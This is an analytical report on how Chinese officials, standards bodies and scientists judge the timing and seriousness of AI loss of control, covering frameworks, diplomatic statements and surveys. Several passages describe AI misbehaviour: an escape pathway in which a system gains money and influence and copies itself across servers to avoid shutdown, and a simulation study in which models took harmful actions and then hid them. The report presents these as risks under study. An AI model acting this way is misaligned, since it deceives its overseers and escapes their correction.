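# How Chinese officials and scientists view the timing and seriousness of AI loss of control

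## What Chinese sources mean by loss of control, and who is speaking

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. Chinese leaders, regulators, state think tanks and scientists have all spoken of the possibility since 2023. It is harder to tell whether the people who shape Chinese AI policy expect it to happen, how soon they think it could, and how much it worries them compared with nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and politically unwelcome content. The difficulty is partly one of vocabulary, and partly that the same phrase can have very different consequences depending on whether a head of state, a standards committee or a professor uses it.

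Much of the discussion concerns AI more capable than current systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most mental work, and superintelligence would far exceed them. Yang (2025), a Fudan University scholar, disputes a common view that AI progresses continuously from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, Yang sees breaks in this progression, including one where AI turns from a tool into an agent.

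Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, which then builds even better AI. A very fast version is called an intelligence explosion. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the outcome as systems beyond human comprehension. This matters for timing because a developer that set off such a process might get little warning before its system became unmanageable. Chinese companies discuss the idea openly. Zhipu, a leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

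### Shikong and kekong

The Chinese term for loss of control is *shikong* (失控), an everyday word that might also describe a skidding car. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature when he wrote *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) for CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He proposed that loss of control occurs when an AI system fails to operate in line with human objectives, or when humans cannot exercise effective oversight and intervention over it. Either condition is enough, so the definition is very broad. A chatbot that ignores an instruction would qualify even if its operator could switch it off immediately.

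Officials do use the word that broadly. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator, issued joint guidelines on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Given the other risks listed, the phrase most likely means an agent malfunctioning during a task. But the CAC's 2025 principle of "preventing loss of control" refers to a threat to human survival.

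A third use of "loss of control" refers to people misusing AI. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, publishes a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. The 2025 edition lists a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, using the Chinese word *shikong*. The passage describes extremists and terrorists using a model to learn how to design and make such weapons. The model does what its users ask, so the danger comes from them. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) accordingly treats the item as misuse and discusses loss of human control separately. TC260 proposes keeping sensitive material out of the training data to address the weapons risk, and using circuit breakers and "one-click control" for AI that escapes human control.

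The two meanings are easy to confuse. The state newspaper China Daily reported a cybersecurity professor's remarks on "runaway risks" to human survival, then introduced the weapons item as a reflection of the same high-stakes focus. TC260's scenario of AI competing with humanity for control, which Tsinghua CISS reprints in both languages, does not contain the word *shikong*. Its heading uses the phrase "departing from human control" (脱离人类控制). Searching the list of risks for *shikong* alone would therefore turn up the item about terrorists and weapons but miss the one about runaway AI.

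*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", is the older policy word and the more slippery one. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, notes that it may refer to political control, to cybersecurity or to a preference for domestic technology. It can also mean human command of a machine. An example of each:

- Political control: TC260 describes "safety guardrails" as filters on a model's inputs and outputs that keep generated content controllable and compliant. Compliance has a political core. The CAC's 2025 standards name 31 safety risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language.
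- Cybersecurity: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tested 15 coding models for faulty code and for readiness to write malware. It rated the risk from one of them "controllable".
- Domestic technology: calls for "independent and controllable" (自主可控) chips and software mean products that a foreign government cannot cut off.
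- Human command: a government white paper on arms control of November 2025 asks for "safe, reliable and controllable military applications" of AI and for weapons that stay under human control.

So the appearance of *kekong* ("controllable") in a speech is weak evidence of worry about runaway AI. In *AI Safety in China #20*, Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, read the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable" in a 2025 essay on national security as suggesting concern about loss of control. But it also called the slogan well known, and a writer can repeat a stock phrase without having any particular danger in mind. A senior leader's use of *shikong* ("loss of control") is better evidence. Arcesati thought Xi Jinping's use of it in July 2026 was the new element in his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, but she was not sure that China's leaders share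 the international safety community's worry about alignment, meaning whether an AI system's goals match those of the people who build it.

### How soon and how bad

Timing and seriousness are separate questions. In November 2025 CAICT proposed ranking AI risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It judged loss of control over AGI very severe but unlikely in the near term, and gave it "medium-low priority", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Quoting only the severity or only the priority would misrepresent how concerned CAICT is.

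For timing, a rough scale of four steps helps in comparing statements:

1. Remote. The speaker puts loss of control in a distant future or calls it unlikely for now, as CAICT did.
2. Cannot be ruled out. The speaker names the possibility and declines to estimate it. TC260 took this position in the first edition of its Framework, in September 2024.
3. Plausible within years. The speaker expects that it could happen soon enough for present officials to have to deal with it.
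4. Signs already visible. The speaker points to behaviour in existing models as an early form of the problem, as TC260 did in September 2026.

Official texts almost never give dates, so it is hard to place any of them on the third step with confidence. TC260's escape scenario, for example, is set only "in the future". Translation can also change a statement's meaning slightly. In the 2025 edition, the Chinese says "it cannot be ruled out" (不排除) that AI will make a sudden leap in intelligence, while the English says it "may". Both are hedged, but the Chinese is a more reluctant acknowledgement of the possibility.

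The fourth step also needs care. Signs of deception in a current model make the danger less hypothetical, but an official who sees them may still believe that a catastrophe is decades away or that engineers will fix the fault.

### Who is speaking, and what their words oblige anyone to do

The table ranks speakers by political authority. The order is approximate, especially in the middle, where a Party journal can have more political authority than a standards committee but much less effect on what a company does.

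| Speaker | Typical text | Practical force |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping and the Politburo | Speeches, resolutions of Party plenums | Directs ministries and provinces; gives companies no specific duty |
| Ministries and the CAC | Regulations, guidelines, diplomatic statements | Regulations bind companies; diplomatic statements do not |
| Standards bodies such as TC260 | Technical standards, the Framework | Mostly voluntary, though regulators can build on them |
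| Party journals such as *Qiushi* | Essays | None; they indicate what the Party finds acceptable to argue |
| State think tanks such as CAICT | Reports, model tests | None directly; the work feeds into standards |
| Scientists who advise the state | Interviews, open letters, expert reports | None |
| Companies | Pledges, internal safety policies | Voluntary |

Among the top leadership, written decisions count for more than remarks. Party plenums meet once or twice a year and set the country's overall direction, so their documents are among the most authoritative signs of what leaders think, according to *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk by Ng, a Concordia AI researcher. The July 2024 plenum called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. Official study materials, with Xi among the editors, placed AI safety beside biological security and natural disasters. These documents put AI safety high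 on the agenda, but they don't specify what developers should test for.

The CAC tells developers what to test for. Its binding rules cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services, and they require developers to register their models and complete a safety self-assessment. Ng found that these rules focused on social stability and data security. She argued that regulators could later add frontier risks, the dangers of the most advanced models, to the self-assessments.

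One case suggests that a warning can be weakened before it becomes a rule. In February 2024 TC260 issued a technical document for the self-assessments that advised providers to watch for long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and self-modification, but included no concrete tests for them. When the committee began turning the document into a national standard, which carries more authority, the first draft that May did not specify those risks. The final versions of China's first national standards on AI security also covered only current harms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. An agency can easily express concern without requiring anything of companies, so this sequence is a better guide than such statements to what TC260 was ready to ask of them at the time.

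The Framework is one of the softer texts. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens the first edition to a governance "toolbox" rather than a new hard law. Even so, four months after that edition, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect.

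It is hard to tell how far essays in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, reflect official policy. They appear with the Party's approval, but jacquesthibs records that some readers took the journal's November 2026 warning about an intelligence explosion as its own view and not a change of policy. CAICT's influence is more practical, since it is central to setting standards, testing models and drafting companies' safety commitments.

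Three scientists appear often in this debate. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, won the Turing Award, the field's highest honour. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar also at Tsinghua, has chaired a government expert committee on AI governance. Zeng Yi directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and has briefed the UN Security Council. All three help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in dealings with foreign AI safety institutes. They have access to officials, though Geopolitechs judged in 2025 that much of the academic debate on AI governance had limited effect on policy.

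Companies have the least authority but see the technology most closely. In December 2024, 17 of them signed a safety pledge that includes testing their models. Ten of them also contributed to the CAC standards that list 31 risks, so the China Media Project doubts that "safety" in the pledge means what a foreign reader would assume.

### How the evidence reaches English readers

Most of the Chinese statements that circulate in English come from organisations that want action on the risk. Concordia AI, for example, both describes the field and participates in it. It publishes a newsletter and an annual report on AI safety in China, runs its own platform for monitoring frontier risks and hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety. That count shows that a research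 community exists, but it can't show on its own how much that community matters relative to the rest of Chinese AI research.

Concordia does report contrary evidence, such as CAICT's ranking and the official summaries of the November 2025 World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. An expert committee at the conference wrote of risks to "even human survival", but Concordia pointed out that the summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. It concluded that experts, and not yet the top leadership, were driving the discussion.

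The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, is more selective. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) compiles statements "demonstrating their desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". The quotations are useful and the footnotes lead back to the originals, but several are not about loss of control. For example, the memo quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's January 2025 warning of a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people neglect. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* makes clear that he meant unrestrained competition between countries.

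A collection of this kind also leaves out dismissals. Thorbecke (2026) notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has called some of the warnings about AI "fearmongering". CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, industry figures in May 2026 were still mainly occupied with chip restrictions, model filing and content rules. An American specialist interviewed that month for ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* probably described official opinion most accurately, saying that the government had raised the subject for discussion but had not settled on a view.

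Diplomatic speeches call for further caution because they are written for foreigners. Critics cited in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* expect Beijing to use safety talks as a pretext for complaining about export controls, and note that Foreign Ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation to the 2024 talks with the United States in Geneva. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, thinks that as Chinese models approach the frontier, leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that they have the same concerns. Officials could have either motive and still be sincerely concerned.

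The Framework addresses both Chinese and foreign readers. TC260 issued the 2024 edition in Chinese and English, and one of its stated aims is consensus among governments and international organisations (SESEC, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, 2024). Sheehan and Singer nevertheless think that its main readers are Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. They point to the domestic standards that followed it, and to the release of the 2025 edition during China's cybersecurity week even though the UN General Assembly was only a week away.

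## 2023 and 2024: scientists warn, and officials name a future possibility

### Two Chinese speakers at the Security Council

On 18 July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI. Two Chinese speakers took part, China's ambassador Zhang Jun and Zeng Yi, an invited expert who said he was giving his "personal view". In May, Zeng and two Tsinghua researchers, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan, had signed a short international statement on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023).

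Zhang Jun (2023) said in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* that AI was "still in its early stage of development". He listed growing concerns about privacy, false information, inequality and jobs, but called only misuse by terrorists or extremists a significant threat to international peace. He mentioned loss of control only as something to prevent. He wanted ethical principles to keep AI from "turning into a runaway wild horse", and humanity to be able to press the "stop button at critical moments". The translation in the record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) has "pause button" instead, which is a little milder. He did not say how likely a runaway AI was, when it might appear or how much damage it could do.

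Zeng was far more alarmed. In *AI for the good of international peace and security*, Zeng (2023) saw a risk of extinction in both the short term and the long term. In the short term, he argued, nobody had found a way to protect people from an AI that exploits human weaknesses, and such an AI would have no understanding of life or death. In the long term, nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind. He added that a solution "may take decades to achieve", which is not a forecast of when superintelligence would arrive.

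The short-term half of the claim is weaker. Zeng told the same meeting that existing systems only seem intelligent, and he did not explain how manipulation by such a system would lead to extinction. He advised keeping AI out of decisions about killing, diplomacy and nuclear weapons, which suggests that he was at least as concerned about people trusting a machine too much as about a machine escaping their control.

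### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's main AI proposal of the year, in a speech to the Belt and Road Forum on 18 October 2023, according to the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Five days later, Zhang Jun, China's permanent representative to the UN, asked the UN to circulate the initiative to the General Assembly (*Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*).

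China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) has a preamble and eleven proposals. Human control appears in one clause of the fifth, which calls on research and development entities to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The same sentence also calls on them to make their systems explainable, their data accurate, and their technology possible for others to monitor and trace. The preamble also calls for AI to be "controllable", but does not specify which sense of *kekong* is meant.

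Beijing asks much more of states on other subjects. It says they should share information about AI governance, obey one another's laws when supplying AI products, act prudently in military uses, and fight misuse by terrorists and organised crime. It also says they should not form exclusive groups or disrupt the AI supply chain to hold other countries back, which is clearly a complaint about American export controls. China also supports talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

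The Initiative gives no date for any danger. It proposes testing "based on AI risk levels" but does not say which risks belong at which level, so it is unclear how serious or urgent Beijing considered runaway AI compared with disinformation. The document is mostly about sovereignty and equal access to technology, but it suggests that human control was an accepted principle of Chinese diplomacy by October 2023.

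Two weeks later, China joined 27 other countries and the EU in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and of possible catastrophic harm.

Senior officials continued to raise the theme abroad. In January 2024 Premier Li Qiang (not the military law specialist of the same name) spoke at Davos of "red lines" that AI must not cross, and in March Foreign Minister Wang Yi included human control among China's aims for AI. The theme was less visible at home. The government's annual work report that March introduced an "AI+" programme to spread AI applications and did not mention AGI. Concordia AI concluded in May 2024 that top leaders had not publicly given AI safety higher priority, and it found no new binding rules on frontier AI in the previous six months.

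### When the scientists thought it could happen

Scientists were more willing to name a period. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) says governments must take seriously the possibility that AI "outperforming human abilities across many critical domains" will arrive "within the current decade or the next", meaning by about 2040. Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin were among the paper's 25 authors. It first circulated in October 2023 and appeared in the journal *Science* in May 2024. The authors were describing a possibility, not making a forecast, and wrote that they did not know how long the missing capabilities would take to develop. They gave this period for the arrival of powerful AI and did not date the loss of control that might follow.

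On severity they were much less guarded. The paper describes how control could slip away:

1. Developers train a system with a reward signal that only partly captures what they want, so the system learns to pursue something else.
2. To pursue it, the system gains people's trust, acquires money and influences decision-makers.
3. To avoid human intervention, it copies itself across servers around the world, as computer worms do.
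4. People can no longer stop it, and the damage could extend to the "marginalization or extinction of humanity".

People could also lose control less noticeably, as companies and armies hand decisions to AI because checking its work costs too much and their competitors have stopped checking.

To deal with the uncertainty over dates, Bengio and colleagues proposed rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Governments could agree on such rules without first agreeing on a timeline. Bengio and colleagues also wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

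Many of the same people met in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The first statement, from October 2023, called misuse a near-term risk and said there was a "serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether". The signatories believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. The Chinese version is stronger, using *jiang* (将), which normally means "will", where the English has "may". This one-character difference in a joint translation may only be loose drafting, so it is safer to conclude that they agreed on a timescale of "decades".

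The statement from a second meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024, changed the period to "within our lifetimes" (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). That period is imprecise because it depends on the signatory's age, and Yao was 77. The meeting's list of five red lines was more useful: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. The signatories now included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, the head of Zhipu and, in a personal capacity, ByteDance's head of research. Yao's entry on the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* page shows that he also signed the third statement, agreed in Venice in September 2024.

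Other senior scientists had different views of the timing. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers three of them.

Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who has led the Beijing Academy of AI, has expected AGI around 2045 since at least 2015. In 2024 he still said that in 20 years AI would be able to do anything humans can do. Yet in 2023 he signed the open letter calling for an immediate six-month pause on training the most powerful models. He evidently thought the danger needed a response well before AGI arrived, although in 2025 he argued for building better defences rather than slowing AI down.

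Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, is mainly concerned with the balance between capability and safety. He thinks the two should advance at the same rate, and he calls this the "AI-45° Law" after the line it would make on a graph. The principle doesn't depend on predicting a date, since any lag in safety is a problem whenever it occurs. His laboratory has done some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities, according to Logogram, whereas Huang's has produced little safety research.

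In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of Chinese AI research, said that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was using "loss of control" in the narrower sense, to describe neural networks that behave unpredictably and that nobody can fully explain, and the harms he had in mind were biased algorithms and deepfake fraud. He does think that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, but he treats that as a separate and conditional danger. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress present failures.

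### How common the concern was

These scientists had access to powerful people. Gao Wen, who had briefed Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018, warned in Party newspapers in late 2023 that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity". Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute for AGI, raised loss of control with delegates to China's top political advisory body. An engineer in a Central Military Commission department also called loss of control a possible existential risk, though his article was mainly about what generative AI could do to political, military and economic security.

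It is much harder to say how many of their colleagues agreed. Wasil and Durgin compared public statements by American and Chinese experts and found concern in both countries about AGI, intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control. They searched for the Chinese term for AGI, used the results to find related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and favored officials and academics likely to advise them. But they looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their comparison, like MIRI's collection, leaves out dismissals. It shows that some respected experts and officials were concerned, and Wasil and Durgin attribute fears of existential risk to "some influential minority" of Chinese scholars.

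Texts chosen for other reasons give a different impression. *Chinese Assessments of AI* (Arcesati and Creemers, 2024) discussed four translated documents by officials, a state think tank and academics. It found that they focused mainly on politically undesirable content, network security and rivalry with the United States, and it reported nothing about loss of control. Four documents are a small sample, but they are probably closer to what an ordinary Chinese official was reading about AI at the time.

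Chinese research on AI safety was growing. Concordia AI published its first report on this research in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. By the Spring 2024 edition, the monthly number of safety papers had more than doubled from an average of 6. That edition listed 11 key research groups, down from 13, because it used a stricter criterion of at least three relevant papers in the past year. The papers include work on watermarks, deepfake detection and defences against hostile prompts, so the increase does not measure concern about loss of control, although some groups had begun to test models for "power-seeking".

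Funding for safety research was small relative to the number of papers published. In one early call for research on aligning large models, the National Natural Science Foundation offered about $400,000 in total, and two of the six topics were about safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Hongjiang and the investor Kai-Fu Lee wanted companies to devote 10 to 20 percent of AI funding or staff to safety.

The best evidence on opinion outside this circle comes from students. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University through online forums open only to current students.

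| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% agreed |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% agreed |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% agreed |
| Pause large-scale AI development for six months | 35.2% in favour, 43.3% against |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3% worried, 63.7% not |

The students also ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans had given a similar ranking in an earlier poll. But when the students had to choose the most concerning risk from AI itself, existential risk was the second most common first choice, after surveillance and loss of privacy. They seem to have thought existential risk from AI was serious but unlikely.

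The students at these two universities are not typical of people in China, and they had to give their WeChat IDs to receive payment, which may have discouraged frank answers to political questions. A month earlier, a poll by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper found that 63 percent of respondents agreed that AI's development might lead to loss of control. Concordia AI cautioned that the sample was unrepresentative and that it was unclear what respondents understood "loss of control" to mean. Respondents could also agree that it "might" happen while thinking it unlikely.

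Only one survey asked Chinese researchers about dates, and it is not very reliable. Zeng Yi's Center for Long-term AI asked students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", which covered everything from human-level AI to superintelligence, and published the results in May 2023. According to Corvino and Li, who give no sample size, 76 percent thought strong AI was achievable, but most thought it would not come before 2050. They also report that around 90 percent expected it only "after 2120", a figure too extreme to rely on. Even going by the 2050 result, most respondents expected strong AI well after the period that Yao and his co-authors wanted governments to take seriously.

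### The first Framework

In September 2024 TC260 brought the idea of runaway AI into an official Chinese risk list, in the first edition of its Framework. The scenario is a single sentence long. As AI develops rapidly, it cannot be ruled out that a system will:

1. obtain external resources on its own, which could mean computing power, money or access to other systems;
2. copy itself, so that switching off one machine would no longer be enough;
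3. become self-aware;
4. seek external power;
5. compete with humans for control.

Most of TC260's scenario closely resembles what Bengio and colleagues had described, and two of the Beijing dialogue's red lines, on self-replication and power-seeking, reappear in it. The important difference is that TC260 included self-awareness. In the scientists' account, a badly specified goal and enough skill to pursue it are all an AI needs to escape human control, whether or not it is self-aware. Including self-awareness made the scenario easier to regard as remote, because an official who thinks machines are nowhere near consciousness can conclude that the whole scenario is far off too.

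The idea that AI might become conscious was common in Chinese discussions. A 2021 paper that Huang Tiejun co-wrote listed "uncontrollability of consciousness" as a source of AGI risk, and Zhang Bo warned of catastrophe if AI developed "subjective consciousness". Logogram thinks Zhang probably meant a combination of long-term goals, situational awareness and the ability to plan. If TC260 meant something similar, its scenario is closer to the scientists' than it looks. Attempts to test for consciousness did not clarify much. One safety benchmark, published by a government-backed industry alliance, checked whether models appealed for rights or showed "anti-humanity tendencies", but a chatbot could do either by imitating science fiction.

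TC260 placed the scenario at the end of its list, among the ethical risks of using AI, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. Still, the Framework went further than Zhang Jun had at the Security Council 14 months earlier by describing what a runaway AI might do. Preventing loss of control became one of its principles only in the 2025 edition.

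## 2025: loss of control enters policy but ranks below nearer dangers

### The year's warnings

In January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven most senior leaders, used the term "gray rhino" at the World Economic Forum in Davos to warn about reckless competition between countries. A gray rhino is a danger that is both likely and neglected, so Ding was implying that the danger was likely, but he was not referring to runaway AI. He compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence. Concordia AI took the phrase seriously because top officials rarely use it, and their earlier uses of it about finance had coincided with government action.

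On 25 April the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi Jinping told the session that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", a phrase the government had never used about AI before, according to Concordia AI. He wanted systems for monitoring the technology, giving early warning of risks and responding to emergencies. The official summary does not mention AGI or any other particular kind of AI, so it is hard to tell whether Xi had loss of control in mind.

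The guest lecturer that day was Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes a keynote he gave in July at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Zheng said that AI was already showing a capacity to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also expected companies and countries rushing to deploy AI for a temporary advantage to weaken human oversight, which is a reason to connect Ding's worry about competition with loss of control. But he spent only one slide on safety and gave no dates, and nothing in the April summary suggests that he told the Politburo the same thing.

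Andrew Yao was much blunter at WAIC in 2024, where he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). In March 2025, researchers at two institutes that Yao leads helped produce evidence that current models can deceive. They and their co-authors ran 12 leading models through 14,400 simulated decisions in crises such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose harmful actions without any malicious instruction and then tried to cover them up. Models with stronger reasoning were often more prone to deception. Because the crises were simulated, the experiment is weak evidence of how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use.

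Yao, Xue Lan and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying then signed the Shanghai statement from the fourth International Dialogue on AI Safety, held from 22 to 25 July. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. They saw growing evidence that future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control", and said some existing models had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine attempts to control them. The group's earlier statements had spoken of "the coming decades" and "our lifetimes". This one still puts escape in the future but says the first signs have appeared. The signatories asked developers to provide assurance that their systems are safe, governments to set red lines that others can verify, and funders to support research on AI that is safe by design.

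Concordia AI thinks the new wording suggests a greater sense of urgency. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement, so its reading is not independent, but the change from the earlier texts is easy to see.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Several of the same people were behind the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. It is a network of existing bodies, with eight founding members:

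- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation;
- three state-backed laboratories, namely the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- CAICT and another think tank under the industry ministry, the China Center for Information Industry Development.

The Association's leadership is informal. Singer and colleagues name Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi as the notable figures who built it, and mention a secretariat only as a future possibility. Fu does not appear on the Association's website, though she publicly promoted its launch. The listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

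The Association represents China abroad and advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself, although some of its members do. In July an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, confirmed that the Association's founders had acted "with the support of the government". Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing supported them mainly to gain a place in international discussions. They proposed that year's WAIC as an early test of the Association's influence at home.

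The result was modest. The Association hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety and used it to release a revised version of the December 2024 voluntary company pledge. The revised pledge commits companies to preventing risks "in frontier fields" without defining those risks.

### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

WAIC also published the Global AI Governance Action Plan, on 26 July. The official text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), has 13 points, most of them about development, infrastructure, data and help for poorer countries. Its safety measures are spread over several of these points:

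- Testing: timely risk assessments, a system for testing and evaluating AI, stricter or looser management according to the level of risk, and regular checks on AI in public services.
- Emergencies: shared information about threats, and preparations for responding to them.
- Research: more investment, and AI that is more transparent and easier to interpret.
- Misuse: ways to trace how people use AI services.
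- Open-source AI: a compliance system and technical safety guidelines for developers who share their work.
- International cooperation: common standards, and platforms through which countries can recognise one another's safety assessments.

The plan does not name loss of control or give a timescale for any danger. "Controllability" appears twice, both times in a list of general aims. The plan even omits the 2023 Initiative's clause about keeping AI under human control. The omission is unlikely to reflect a change of position, because Premier Li Qiang said at the conference's opening ceremony that humans should always control AI. But it suggests that the drafters saw no need to address the subject separately.

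Testing and emergency planning would help against a runaway system as well as a cyberattack. Concordia AI questioned how much these measures would achieve, because the plan was issued in the conference's name rather than directly by the central government, and no public body was responsible for carrying it out.

### The second Framework

TC260 was more explicit than the diplomats. Its loss-of-control scenario in the 2024 Framework began with an AI system obtaining outside resources. Framework 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, adds a sudden "leap" in intelligence before the 2024 steps.

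If AI can improve abruptly, as in the new opening, slow progress so far is less reassuring, and officials could have little time to act between the first clear warning and the loss of control. TC260 still gives no date or likelihood, and says only that the scenario "cannot be ruled out". The drafters may have made the change partly because AI had just surprised them. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) notes that the preface describes the previous year's breakthroughs as "beyond expectation", and the leap in the scenario is also beyond expectation.

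TC260 also included "preventing loss of control" alongside trustworthy use in a governing principle. A new appendix puts human control first among the principles for trustworthy AI, and people should make the final decision at critical stages of a system's operation. The CAC published a commentary on its website by an outside expert, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who wrote that the Framework's purpose now extended to the long-term survival of humanity.

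The Framework still listed loss of control among the "derivative" risks, its category for AI's wider effects on society, near unemployment and emotional dependence on chatbots. Its other two main categories cover risks that arise when people apply AI and "inherent" risks, which come from flaws in the technology. Bengio and colleagues had traced loss of control to such a flaw, a badly specified goal, so TC260's classification fits their explanation poorly.

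Sheehan and Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, read the second edition as a significant step towards planning for catastrophic risks. Their main caveat is that it is not binding. It also covers nearly thirty risks without showing how the Party ranks them, and they expected politically sensitive content to remain a priority. They judged that Beijing still gave development more weight than risk, "in both rhetoric and practice". But they thought China was likely to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

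TC260's follow-up to the Framework was uneven. The Framework included preventing loss of control as a principle. A week later, on 22 September, TC260 issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, which cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. One example of the most serious level is AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no reference to loss of control in the guidelines. Ten days after publishing the Framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks, building on a scale that runs from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In January, TC260 had proposed a guide to building "guardrails" against loss of control, but it was unclear whether anyone was writing the guide.

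### CAICT's ranking

On 24 November CAICT published the year's clearest official or semi-official judgement on timing. According to Concordia AI's summary, CAICT used severity, likelihood and technological maturity to set four levels of priority.

| Priority | Kind of risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High | Risks that already appear in current systems (no specific examples) | Severe and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low severity, but likely, and the technology is mature |
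| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI | Very severe, but unlikely in the near term, and the technology is immature |
| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage, or threats of limited scope | Little present danger |

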